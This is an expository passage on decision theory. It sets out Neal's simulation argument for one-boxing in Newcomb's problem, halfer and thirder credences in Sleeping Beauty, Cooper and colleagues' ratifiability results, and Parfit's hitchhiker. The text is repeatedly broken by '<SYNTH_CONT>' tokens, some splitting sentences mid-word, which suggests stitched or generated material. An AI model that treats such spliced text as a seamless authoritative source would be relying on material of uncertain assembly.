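When R is close to 1, the advantage of taking one box is about twice as large under EDT as under CDT. Neal explains that there are two versions of the chooser, one real and one simulated. If both take one box instead of two, the real person gains $999,000, and each version contributes $499,500 of it. CDT counts only what one version's choice causes, while EDT also counts what that choice indicates about the other version. Both formulas give $499,500 when R is 0.5, because one version's choice is then no evidence about what the other does.

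Averaging the payoffs over being real and being simulated gives a simpler table:

| | The other version takes one | The other version takes both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| She takes both boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is now better by $499,500 in both columns. Dominance, which used to be the two-boxer's best argument, supports taking one box.

CDT's figure doesn't depend on R as long as the predictor's mistakes come from the simulated and real choosers disagreeing. Neal mentions another source of error, a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after a good simulation, which would reduce the advantage of one-boxing. If the assistant filled them wrongly 30% of the time, a simulated chooser who took one box would raise the probability of the million from 0.3 to 0.7. One-boxing would be worth $400,000 more if she was simulated and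 $1,000 less if she was real, for an average advantage of $199,500.

### How little credence is enough

Nobody has to accept a credence of 1/2 to reach Neal's conclusion. Let s be the chooser's credence that she is the simulation. Under CDT, one-boxing is better when:

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

1,001,000 × s > 1,000

s > 1/1001

The threshold is just under 0.1%. It is low because a simulated chooser who takes both boxes costs the real person $1 million, a thousand times what a real chooser loses by taking one. If the prize were $10,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold would be 1/11.

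A chooser can therefore seriously doubt the premises and still take one box. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the predictor uses simulation, a one in ten chance that such a simulation would be conscious, and, if both are true, an even chance that she is the simulation. Her credence that she is the simulation is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, about five times the threshold.

The possibility of simulation gives a causalist a reason to care about the predictor's accuracy. Accuracy is evidence about how the predictor works, though once she knows that, it makes no difference to what her choice can cause. A statistical method can explain a record of 77%, but a record of 99.99% over thousands of varied people is harder to explain without simulation. Neal follows CDT in both cases, taking both boxes in the first and one box in the second.

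A predictor's long perfect record is also evidence of cheating. One reader of Aaronson's blog post thought it simpler to suppose that the predictor was a wizard or a stage magician who changed the contents after the choice. One-boxing would then cause the million to be there, and the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of 1/1000. Neal rules out cheating by stipulating that his participants are confident they have understood the set-up. But the comparison suggests that the threshold is low mainly because one prize is so much larger than the other. A causalist who gave 0.2% credence to almost any story in which one-boxing causes the box to be full would have enough reason to one-box.

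### Whether accurate prediction requires simulation

Several of Aaronson's readers doubted his claim that the problem is you-complete. One, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes someone takes, and that choice might involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she could base the choice on any feeling or childhood memory, so the predictor has to be ready for all of them. Another reader pointed out that people have limited computing power and can't make a choice depend on any arbitrary aspect of their experience. Aaronson then said, more carefully, that the predictor needs to capture only the person's choice and whatever it might depend on, but that this still means creating another instance of her at the moment she chooses.

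The more careful version is easier to defend but covers fewer people. Somebody who decides by counting the letters in her memories is very hard to predict. If somebody has written three articles in defence of two-boxing, though, a predictor could read one of them and predict her choice correctly. Wolfgang made a similar point about Aaronson's own solution. If it became famous, the predictor could check whether each person knew and accepted it. If everyone accepted it, the predictor would expect everyone to take one box, and taking both would again be the better choice.

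High accuracy requires simulation only if the people being predicted include enough hard cases. Neal's conditions make hard cases more likely, because they give everyone time to reconsider. A chooser who knows that she is an easy case has less reason to believe that the predictor simulated her, unless it uses the same method on everyone. Neal wrote in 2006 that anyone who wants the problem taken seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how such accurate predictions could come about without simulation or backward causation.

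Cooper and colleagues consider whether the argument needs a literal simulation at all. Perhaps something counts as the chooser only because of how it behaves or functions. If so, a chooser who believes that the prediction will match her choice exactly should treat it like an exact copy of herself and allow that she might be an entity in the predictor's mind. This would extend the argument to predictors that don't simulate her, but it also makes the argument harder to believe. She can be fairly sure that she isn't a slip of paper with "one box" written on it, even if the slip matches her choice perfectly.

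### Whether the simulation would be conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what a system does, not what it is made of. On this view, a computer that reproduced the chooser's brain processes closely enough would be conscious, and its thoughts would feel the same to it as hers do to her. As Aaronson points out, she couldn't tell whether she was the simulation by pinching herself, because the simulated chooser would pinch herself too.

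Someone who rejects functionalism might think that the simulation would be what philosophers call a "zombie", something that behaves like a person but has no experiences. A chooser who has experiences could then conclude that she is real. Neal thinks she should treat such a predictor like a statistical one, which for him means taking both boxes. The zombie's choice would still determine what was in the box, but it wouldn't be her choice.

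The argument therefore depends on whether functionalism is true, which is an unsettled question in the philosophy of mind, but it doesn't require much confidence that it is. A credence of about 0.2% in functionalism would be enough if the person choosing would have an even chance of being the simulation given functionalism, and had no doubts about anything else.

### Whether anyone could copy a brain

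If the world obeyed classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule of a person without disturbing her and calculate what she would do. Quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation of a person and her surroundings, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem).

A good simulation might still be possible if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure without doing much damage. Neal calls this an empirical question that nobody can yet answer. He guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very similar to the chooser. For some people, though, he thinks this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently, because their decisions might depend on the exact timing of a thought.

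Aaronson also treats it as an open question whether minds can be copied. He believes that the brain's computation and memory are classical, but he takes seriously the possibility that it amplifies microscopic quantum events into differences in behaviour. If minds can't be copied, all the puzzles about copies go away, and he sees no other way to avoid them. He also warns that the puzzles are no evidence that copying is impossible, since the universe need not be free of philosophical difficulties.

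Neal notes that if the participant were an AI on a standard digital computer, the predictor could predict its choice perfectly by copying its exact state and running the copy on a faster machine. The copy would need the same artificial environment, with no outside input such as live video. Neal doesn't assume that an AI should choose as a person should. It isn't clear, for example, whether two identical runs would produce one conscious being or two. If they would produce two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors would also produce two.

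### Whether the simulation would care about the money

A simulated chooser will never spend the million, and she will probably stop existing soon after she decides. A chooser who would not care about the real person if she were a simulation can ignore the possibility that she is one, because nothing she did as a simulation would matter to her. She then faces the original problem, and takes one box under EDT and both under CDT.

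Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated chooser has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that such indifference would be coherent. Everyone changes from minute to minute, he argues, so a person who cared only about "me", and not about people very like her, would have no reason to care about her own future self.

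The comparison with a future self is imperfect because the simulated chooser won't become the real one. It is also in some tension with Neal's own conditions for a Newcomb's problem, under which participants have no wish to affect what another participant receives. Part of the dispute is whether the real person counts as another participant.

In 2006, Neal proposed avoiding this problem by supposing that the chooser always intended to give the money to a worthy charity. She then wants the charity to have it whether she is real or simulated, so she needs no special sympathy for her double. Aaronson assumes that a simulated chooser still aims to maximise the real one's earnings.

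She doesn't need to care much about the real person for the argument to work. If she has a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation, and values a dollar for the real person at w times a dollar for herself, one-boxing is better under CDT when w × 1,000,000 > 1,000, which means she values the real person's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent. Ordinary selfishness probably wouldn't defeat the argument, though complete indifference would.

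### What the simulation is for

A chooser who believes that she may be a simulation also needs a belief about how the predictor will use the result to know which choice would help the real person. If the predictor followed the opposite rule and put the million in the box only when it expected the person to take both, a simulated chooser would help the real person by taking both boxes. She can't check the rule, because if she is simulated, her evidence about the outside world comes from whoever runs the simulation.

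Let s be her credence that she is a simulation for the usual predictor, t her credence that she is a simulation for the opposite one, and r her credence that she is real. Under CDT, one-boxing is better when:

(s − t) × 1,000,000 > r × 1,000

If s and t are equal, she should take both boxes, no matter how likely it is that she is simulated. If r is close to 1, s has to exceed t by about 0.001 for taking only one box to be the better choice.

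There is a reasonable case that s is larger. A predictor that wants to know what someone will do in a situation has to simulate her in that situation. A predictor with the opposite rule would normally simulate someone who had heard the opposite rule, so a chooser who has heard the usual rule is more likely to be part of a prediction about a game with the usual rule. This reply assumes that the simulation is run to predict how she will act in this same game. Someone might instead run it to study how people reason about boxes, or for no purpose that she could guess.

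In those cases, there might be no real participant and no money. Neal sets this possibility aside, although he admits that it would be a large worry for anyone who knew that a predictor could simulate her thoughts. It does less damage to the calculation than the opposite rule does. If there is no money, neither choice makes a difference, so the possibility drops out and only the ratio of s − t to r matters. It does reduce the stakes, because a chooser who thinks that there is probably no money should expect to gain less from choosing well. (A similar thought applies even to boxes whose contents are visible, since an empty box might be part of a simulation.)

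### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

Someone who might be the simulation doesn't know that the predictor filled the boxes before she began to deliberate. Neal accepts that this could count as violating the conditions of Newcomb's problem. If it does, he says, a Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible. Otherwise it is possible, and taking one box may be the right choice.

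Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and evidentialists count this in favour of EDT. But if a predictor can be that accurate only by simulating the person choosing, causalists can recommend one-boxing too, so the example no longer favours EDT over CDT. The two theories then disagree only when the predictor is statistical and moderately accurate, and in those cases Neal favours taking both boxes.

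This depends on an explanation of one-boxing's appeal that may be wrong. Most people who want to take one box notice that one-boxers get rich, and have never wondered whether they are a simulation. An evidentialist can say that getting rich was their reason all along, and that the causalist reaches the same answer by different reasoning in one special case.

A causalist who still wants to take both boxes might stipulate that the chooser knows she is real, but this is hard to reconcile with an accurate predictor. Suppose that a red light comes on in the real room and never in the simulated one. The real chooser sees it, learns that she is real and takes both boxes under CDT. The simulated chooser sees no light and takes one box, so the predictor is wrong about every causalist who reasons this way. If the predictor also puts the light in the simulation, the chooser can no longer infer from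 it that she is real.

### Three simulations and a vote

A predictor that couldn't simulate someone perfectly might run several simulations and go with the majority. There would be no point if they all had to make the same choice, so Neal supposes that the chooser deliberately randomises and that each version of her does so independently. He takes the case of three simulations. Every version takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box if at least two of the three simulations take one. The probability that the box is full is:

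q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real person receives the million with probability q, and gets the extra $1,000 whenever she takes both boxes, so her expected payoff is:

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p)

This is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which gives p = 0.99983. She should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. Her expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if she always took one box.

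If each version of the person has a chance e of taking both boxes, the real person gains $1,000 × e on average. She loses the million only if at least two of the three simulations take both, which has a probability of about 3e². When e is 1/6000, she gains about 16.7 cents and loses about 8.3, which leaves a net gain of about eight cents. Randomising doesn't help when there is only one simulation. The box is then full with probability p, the chance that each version takes only one box, and Aaronson had already shown that her expected payoff is highest when p is 1.

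The chooser can reach the same value of p without taking an outsider's view. There are four versions of her, so Neal gives her a credence of 1/4 that she is real and 3/4 that she is one of the simulations. A simulated choice changes the result only if the other two simulations are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore:

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

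This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, as before. EDT and CDT agree here because Neal assumes that her evidence about the other versions comes from the probability she chooses, not from the outcome of her randomising.

Neal thinks the example refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who necessarily makes one choice. If they were, the best she could do would be to take one box every time, for exactly $1,000,000. She does better only because the real person sometimes takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one. But the example is a problem only for the view that they must always act alike. All four versions use the same value of p, so someone who thinks of them as a single chooser could still say that they share a policy.

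Under Neal's formula, however, CDT can still recommend taking both boxes when there are three simulations. If p is 0, so that every version always takes both boxes, the advantage of one-boxing is −$250. No single simulated choice could change the majority, and a real chooser would lose $1,000 by taking one box. A causalist who expected all her copies to take both boxes would therefore have no reason to do otherwise, and the real person would receive only $1,000 even if she had reasoned correctly. With three simulations, CDT's recommendation depends on what she expects the other versions to do, whereas with one simulation it recommends one-boxing regardless.

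## How likely it is that you are inside the prediction

In Neal's calculation, the chooser knew that the predictor had simulated her once, so there were two versions of her and she had a credence of 1/2 in being each one. If she isn't sure that the predictor ran a simulation, she has to work out both what the predictor did and which version of herself she is. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, and have mostly debated it using an example without a predictor.

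### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each time, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

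*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. Elga notes that Piccione and Rubinstein had discussed it in a 1997 paper on decisions with imperfect memory that gave reasons for two answers without choosing between them.

Halfers answer 1/2. Before she fell asleep, Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2, because the coin was fair. She was also certain that she would wake up at least once, so waking up gives her no new information about the coin.

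Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga's main argument needs only a single run, in which Beauty could be in any of three positions: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so her credences in the two tails positions should be equal. Now suppose the researchers wake her on Monday and toss the coin afterwards, which shouldn't affect her answer. If she learned it was Monday, she would know that the fair coin had not yet been tossed, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Her credences in the two Monday positions should therefore also be equal, which makes all three 1/3.

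Both answers have a cost. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, even though she knows that it will be 1/3 on Monday and that she won't have learned anything new about the coin by then. Elga accepts this. He thinks that her credence changes because her own position in time has become relevant to how the coin landed. A halfer has trouble if someone tells her that it is Monday. Neal points out that, by the usual rule for updating on evidence, her credence in heads should then rise to:

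(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Beauty would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin was about to land heads, which Neal calls ridiculous. Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007) rejects both standard views in favour of a hybrid. On the hybrid view, as Neal describes it, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday.

Neal also offers a version without the drug. A sailor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each of two women, who live in different ports. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. One of his children knows all this, but not which city comes first or whether she has a half-sibling. She was certain to be born if the coin landed tails and had a 1/2 chance of being born if it landed heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. Neal thinks Beauty's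 wakings are like the sailor's possible children. A halfer can reply that the child might never have been born, whereas Beauty was always going to wake up.

### What Beauty should bet

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. Under CDT, she values the bet by what accepting it on this occasion would cause:

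- As a halfer: 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3 = −$0.50, so she refuses.
- As a thirder: 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = +$0.33, so she accepts.

On Sunday, she would have wanted to accept, because she wins twice if the coin lands tails, for an expected gain of 1/2 × $4 − 1/2 × $3 = $0.50. Neal counts this in favour of thirding.

However, the result depends on the decision rule. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes earlier writers' objection that a halfer who follows EDT values her options differently. Accepting now is evidence that she also accepts on the other day, so tails is worth $4 to her rather than $2. She values the bet at +$0.50 and accepts it.

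A thirder who follows EDT can go wrong in the opposite direction, because she counts the extra waking twice, in her credence and in the payoff. If the loss after heads were $5, she would value the bet at 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 5 = +$1, although on Sunday it was worth −$0.50. If Beauty combines thirding with CDT or halfing with EDT, the bets she accepts in these examples match what she would have wanted on Sunday.

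Other bets haven't settled the matter. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) argues that it is a mistake to assume that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. He finds that, under a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, a halfer is still vulnerable to a Dutch book (a set of bets that together guarantee a loss) but a thirder isn't. On the other side, Shaw (2013) argues that in a more complicated game the thirder decides wrongly and the halfer rightly, whether they follow EDT or CDT. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017) starts from Shaw's game.

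### A predictor that simulates half the time

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor for Newcomb's problem that works much like the Sleeping Beauty experiment. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Its accuracy is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75.

After heads, there is one version of the chooser. After tails, there are two. Both halfers and thirders split their credence evenly between versions that exist in the same world, but they give different credences to the worlds:

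| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| She is real and the predictor guessed | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| She is real and the predictor simulated her | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She is the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With the usual prizes, she takes one box under CDT whether she is a halfer or a thirder. One-boxing is better by 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250 for a halfer, and by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 = $332,667 for a thirder.

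Thirders and halfers can choose differently when the prize is smaller. Suppose a full opaque box holds only $2,500. Before the game, the chooser would want to be a one-boxer, since one-boxers expect 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxers expect 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. If she is a thirder following CDT, she does take one box, because she calculates that it is better by 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000 = about $167. If she is a halfer following CDT, she calculates that one-boxing is worse by $125 and takes both boxes.

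Thirding agrees with the earlier plan here because it weights each version of the chooser in proportion to how often that version is expected to occur, so CDT counts every version's causal contribution correctly. There are 1.5 versions on average, and multiplying the thirder's advantage from one-boxing by 1.5 gives exactly the $250 by which one-boxers do better than two-boxers. Halfing gives less weight to the versions that share a world, including the simulation, which is the only version that can affect the opaque box.

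### A predictor that may not simulate at all

Most people who wondered about this would just be unsure how the predictor works, without knowing of any coin. Let m be the chooser's credence that the predictor runs one conscious simulation of her, before she takes into account that she is one of the versions choosing. If it doesn't run one, suppose there is only the real chooser and nothing she does can affect the box.

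A halfer's credence that she is the simulation is then m/2. A thirder divides the expected number of simulations, m, by the expected number of versions, 1 + m, so her credence is m/(1 + m). When m is 1/2, these credences are the 1/4 and 1/3 in the table. When m is 1, both are 1/2, which was Neal's figure.

With the usual prizes, CDT favours one-boxing if the chooser's credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1001. The conditions on m are:

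Halfing: m/2 > 1/1001, so m > 0.002

Thirding: m/(1 + m) > 1/1001, so m > 0.001

This is a worked illustration, and nobody has measured m for a real predictor. It shows that the choice between halfing and thirding rarely affects what a causalist should do. It matters only when m is between about 0.001 and 0.002, and anyone whose credence is that low probably can't say which side of the line it falls on. The larger uncertainties are about whether the predictor simulates people and whether the simulations are conscious. (The chooser in the previous section who arrived at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 was reasoning as a halfer with m at 0.01. As a thirder, she would have arrived at 0.0099.)

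The difference grows if the predictor might run many simulations. Suppose her credence is 0.001 that it runs a million of them and 0.999 that it runs none. A halfer's credence that she is simulated is still about 0.001. A thirder expects 1,000 simulated versions and one real one, so she is 99.9% confident that she is simulated. Many people find this hard to accept. Neal discusses Bostrom's example of a "presumptuous philosopher" who is nearly certain that a cosmological theory is true because it implies a trillion times as many observers as its rival. Neal doesn't think the example refutes this way of reasoning, partly because he distrusts conclusions from such extreme cases.

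The thirder's decision is more sensible than her credence might suggest. If the predictor runs N simulations and acts on the choice of one picked at random, each simulation has only a 1/N chance of affecting the box. This offsets the larger number of simulations, so the thirder's threshold is m > 0.001 for any N. The halfer's threshold is (N + 1)/(N + 1000), which rises from about 0.002 with one simulation to about 0.09 with a hundred, so redundant simulations can change which choice is better for a halfer who follows CDT.

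### The question that Cooper and colleagues ask

A policy is a rule for acting, such as "take one box" or "take one box with probability 0.9". The ex ante optimal policy is the one a reasoner would have wanted to commit to before entering the situation. In Newcomb's problem, that is one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can always allow the ex ante optimal policy when combined with suitable self-locating credences.

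They judge policies in advance as an evidentialist would, by what each policy indicates about everything that depends on it. A causalist might judge them differently. If a predictor based its prediction on her DNA at birth, committing to one-boxing later would not cause it to fill the box, so planning ahead would give her no reason to take one box.

To "allow" a policy here means to count it as ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if a reasoner who expects to follow it finds that no other action would have better causal consequences, so she has no reason to deviate. A problem can have several ratifiable policies, and Cooper and colleagues ask only whether the best policy is among them.

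Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding when everything that depends on the reasoner's policy is an exact copy of her. Cooper and colleagues cite Briggs (2010) as related work. Most predictors and relatives aren't exact copies, so Cooper and colleagues describe each one with a dependence function F, which takes the probability p that the reasoner performs an act and returns the probability that the other party does the corresponding thing. For an exact copy, F(p) = p. The 75% predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that she takes one box.

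### Three simulations and a twin

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin, Theodora, robbing a bank, and each has to choose whether to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, and she makes the decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she refuses to testify both times. Dorothea cares only about her own payoffs:

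| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, each of Theodora's decisions will be to cooperate with probability:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This formula is exactly what would result if, at each decision, Theodora ran three independent simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora isn't simulating anyone, but Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations and one real Dorothea. Under thirding, she has credence 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is in one of the simulations.

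If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is in a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations for that decision disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's probability of cooperating by 2/3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates at her other decision, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. The overall advantage of cooperating is:

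6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88, and both policies are ratifiable. Always defecting is ratifiable too, because when p is 0 the simulations never disagree, so cooperating can only lower her payoff. The expected payoffs are about 2.19 when p is 0.88, 2.08 for always defecting and 1.68 when p is 0.36.

The best policy is therefore ratifiable, as Cooper and colleagues prove it must be, but so is the worst. Dorothea could compare the three ratifiable policies and choose the best, but then she would be judging whole policies from the outside. The self-locating credences were supposed to let her reach a good decision from her own position, but here they only narrow her options to three.

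### When no set of simulations fits

The simulation model works exactly only if the dependence function can be written as a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues give a second version of the example that fails this condition. Dorothea takes a pill that has a 0.2 chance of making her choose at random, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate both times with that same probability, so the probability for each decision is √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations reproduces this square root. But the ex ante optimal policy is simply to intend to cooperate every time.

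One solution is an approximation in which Theodora runs N simulations at each decision and uses the share that cooperate in place of p. As N grows, her behaviour gets arbitrarily close to the square root, and once N is large enough, always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy. But there are now 2N simulations for Theodora's decisions and only one version of Dorothea making her own decision, so as the approximation improves, Dorothea becomes more confident that she isn't making her own decision.

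The simulations only have to match how Theodora's behaviour responds to small changes around the policy that Dorothea expects to follow, because ratifiability depends only on those changes. They don't have to match that behaviour for every p. If Dorothea expects always to cooperate, one simulation for each decision is enough. She then has a credence of 1/3 that she is at her own decision and 2/3 that she is in one of Theodora's simulations, and cooperating is better by 4/15.

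Cooper and colleagues' last method, Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), does without simulations. Ordinary thirding counts how many times each version of the reasoner is expected to occur. GGT counts how many times each dependent party is expected to act and multiplies that by a weight, which must be large enough to account for how strongly the party's behaviour responds to the reasoner's policy. GGT also specifies what the reasoner's action would become if she were that party. For example, if she is the predictor's forecast, choosing to take one box might mean that the predictor fills the box with probability 0.75.

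Their results depend on the shape of the dependence function:

| Dependence function | What Cooper and colleagues show |
|---|---|
| Polynomial without negative coefficients | A finite set of simulations reproduces it, and every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable |
| Continuous (no jumps) | Increasingly good simulation models exist, and some sequence of policies ratifiable in them approaches the ex ante optimal ones |
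| Differentiable (no jumps or sharp corners) | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under GGT |
| Discontinuous | In some cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating credence makes the optimal policy ratifiable |

The result for continuous functions is weaker than it may seem, because many bad policies could also be limits of ratifiable ones if the series of approximations is strange enough. The ex ante optimal policies are special because they can be approached under every series.

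### Poisoned wine

In the example for the last row, a predictor poisoned a bottle of wine yesterday if it foresaw any chance, however small, that the reasoner would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100. The dependence function is 0 when p is 0 and 1 for any p above zero, and the ex ante optimal policy is never to drink.

Suppose she expects never to drink. If she is the real person, the wine is safe and she would do better to drink it. If she is inside the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink whether the wine is poisoned or not. Any nonzero credence that she is the real person is therefore enough to make her want to drink, so never drinking isn't ratifiable.

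She could avoid this by giving no credence to being the real person, or by giving some credence to facing poisoned wine, which has no chance of happening under her policy. Cooper and colleagues rule out both by requiring a reasoner to give some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to situations that have no chance of arising.

Continuity doesn't guarantee that the best policy is ratifiable if the versions of her can't randomise independently. In another of their examples, a reasoner can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. She does well by picking a box at random if the two versions can randomise independently. But if they always act alike, she can never win by taking a box, so the best policy is to take neither.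 This policy isn't ratifiable, because if she expects to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding $3, and paying $1 for one looks like a good deal.

### Credences that fit the answer

When a predictor runs simulations, whether the chooser is one of them is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. GGT applies the same kind of credence to forecasts and relatives that simulate nobody. The previous section mentioned the argument that anything that behaves exactly as she does might count as her. It is harder to say whether these credences describe where she might be or only reproduce a choice that someone had already decided was right.

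Cooper and colleagues have an answer to the charge that they are simply fitting the credences to the choice. They say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, but they don't let the credences depend on how much the reasoner values each outcome, which rules out the crudest kind of wishful thinking. If the payoffs change, the credences for a given policy stay the same and have to work for the new problem too.

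But the credences depend on which model she uses. The 75% predictor might toss a coin and simulate her only on tails, which gives a thirder a credence of 1/3 that she is simulated. Or it might always simulate her and then, a quarter of the time, do the opposite of what the result calls for, which gives her 1/2. Both models have the same dependence function and the same best policy. If these were two different machines, she could reasonably want to know which one she was facing, but if the predictor simulates nobody, there is no such fact to find out. GGT with a weight of 1 on the forecast gives a credence of 1/2 that she is the forecast, and a weight of 2 gives 2/3. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many choices of weight will work. Because the credence can take so many values without being wrong, it looks more like a step in a calculation than a belief about where she is.

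Dorothea may also have to ignore what she can see. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, she can look down and tell which twin she is. If she is certain of the answer, CDT gives her no reason to cooperate, however similarly they think. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow a reasoner to give credence to being someone whose observations differ from her own. Beauty doesn't have to do this in Elga's argument for thirding, because her possible positions all seem the same to her.

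The formulas also aren't limited to parties with minds. If the smoking lesion affects how people reason about decisions, Susan's policy is evidence about whether she has the lesion, so the lesion could have a dependence function too. Under GGT, she could then abstain from smoking because she gives some credence to being located in the lesion, where her choice would help determine whether it is present. Few causalists would accept that as a causal reason to abstain. An evidentialist could get the same recommendation directly from the correlation, without giving any credence to being located in the lesion.

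## Choosing a policy for a predictor who is absent or hypothetical

Cooper and colleagues looked for credences that would allow a causalist to follow the ex ante optimal policy. A chooser could also follow that policy without such credences, because she would have wanted to commit to it. In the standard Newcomb problem, this makes no difference to an evidentialist, who takes one box anyway. But when a chooser already knows what the predictor did, her choice can't cause the benefit or give her any evidence about it, so CDT and EDT can both recommend an act she would have wanted to rule out in advance.

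### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known example. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying, and he leaves her behind if he thinks she is. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. The driver is a predictor because he acts on a forecast of whether she will pay.

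Suppose she has reached the city and cares only about her own payoff. Under CDT she keeps the money, because paying would cost $1,000 and cause nothing she wants. Under EDT she also keeps it, because she already knows she is alive and paying would give her no further good news. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

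The ex ante optimal policy is to pay. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, the two policies are worth:

Pay: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $989,010

Don't pay: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying remains the better policy as long as his accuracy is above about 0.50025.

### When both boxes are transparent

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone on seeing that it is full. If she sees the million and follows CDT, she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An evidentialist also takes both here, because she can already see what is in the box and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

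With 99% accuracy, and assuming that she would take both boxes if the second were empty, the policies are worth:

One box when full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes when full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's. The payoffs bear them out, since each one differs by exactly $1,000:

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
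|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, pays | $999,000 | Full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Rescued, doesn't pay | $1,000,000 | Full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Left in the desert | $0 | Empty, takes both | $1,000 |

Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying someone who saved their life, may sway them. The second explanation weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for following ex ante policies. If people want to pay because they value honesty or gratitude, paying isn't a pure loss to them, and CDT could recommend it too.

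Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an evidentialist would pay for a blindfold in the transparent case. If she can't see the million, she takes one box, and the predictor can foresee that. Like Professor Evidentia with her fingers in her ears, she expects that learning something true would leave her worse off. Someone who follows the ex ante policy gains nothing from the blindfold, because she takes one box with or without it.

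The transparent case changes if the chooser may be a simulation. To find out what she would do on seeing a full box, a simulating predictor has to show its simulation a full box. Seeing the million therefore doesn't prove that it is really there. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. If the real person would also take one box, a simulated choice of one box raises the real payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is better when:

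s × 999,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

s > 0.001

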